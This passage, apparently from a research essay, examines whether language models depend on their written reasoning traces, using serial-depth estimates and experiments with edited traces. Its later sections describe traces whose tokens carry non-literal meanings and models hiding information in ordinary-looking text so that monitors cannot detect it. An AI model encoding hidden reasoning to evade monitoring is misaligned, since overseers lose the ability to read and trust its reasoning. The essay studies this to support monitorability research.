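If the swapped traces in Valmeekam and colleagues' experiments contained no useful information about the maze being solved, then a single forward pass gave their networks enough sequential computation to find each next cell of the path.

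These limits are far too high to settle most cases in this field. Finding c from a takes two operations, and the longest school arithmetic problems took 23. It is also hard to prove that a problem has no solution with fewer sequential steps. The theory rules out very long hidden computations but does not show which short ones a model has learned to do without writing out the steps.

In practice, networks often need a trace much sooner. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained 12-layer networks on invented facts such as "Alice works at this company" and "this company is based in that city". The networks saw every fact, but saw questions that chained facts together for only 90 percent of the people and things. The network trained with traces answered every chained question about the rest correctly, while the one trained on answers alone got them all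 wrong.

A rough formula from Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, shows how far this is from the theoretical limit. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, activations of size *d* and a text of *S* tokens, the depth is about

*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. Pengmei's networks have 12 layers and activations of size 768, which gives a depth of about 750 for a text of 64 tokens. That leaves plenty of room for two lookups, and the answer-only network did chain facts correctly for the people and things in its training questions. It had not learned a method that carried over to the others.

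Experiments are therefore the main way to find out whether a model needs its trace. The fine-tuned multiplication model struggled to answer directly once both numbers had three digits and failed completely on larger ones. On the four-digit problems, it needed the trace and usually followed edits to it. The shortcuts appeared in substeps it could do without the written digits, such as multiplying by 1.

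How much the answer depends on the written steps can also change during training. Early on, Pengmei and colleagues' networks often gave correct answers after traces that skipped or contradicted steps, and the traces became consistent with the answers only later.

The theoretical limit also depends on the type of model. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research find that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and that depth has grown slowly. A model that feeds its activations back into itself without writing tokens multiplies its depth by the number of times it does so. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor through its traces than the company's earlier models, and Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may be part of the reason. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

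### Steps that don't mean what they appear to mean

Even if a model must use the tokens it writes to reach its answer, it may not use them according to their plain meaning. For example, a model might always write b one too high and subtract 1 when it reads b back. For the problem with a = 3, it writes b = 8 and answers 14. The trace is invalid, but the answer still depends on it. If an experimenter changes the 8 to 9, the model answers 16, while a literal reading of the trace would give 18. A good editing test therefore checks which answer the model gives, not just whether the answer changes.

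A trace can work without readable values. In the multiplication experiments, one version of the model was trained to store the results of single-digit multiplications in special vectors instead of digits, and its accuracy was almost the same as with the full written trace.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can in principle hide information in ordinary-looking text without any monitor being able to detect it, and they expect that a model could be trained to do this. They also cite experiments in which models that needed their written reasoning struggled to hide it from a monitor. Imitating human text gives tokens their usual meanings, but later training for correct answers could weaken the link between tokens and those meanings. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to be able to calculate depth before training begins, so they count a trace as text even if training garbles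 it, which means that a low depth does not guarantee a readable trace.

Solver traces leave less room for hidden meanings than free-form reasoning does. When A* breaks ties in a fixed way, a model writing a correct trace has no choices it could use to encode something else. Random tie-breaking gives it some. The model could still use the tokens of a correct trace differently from A*, for example by working out the path from the distances without following the order of the search.
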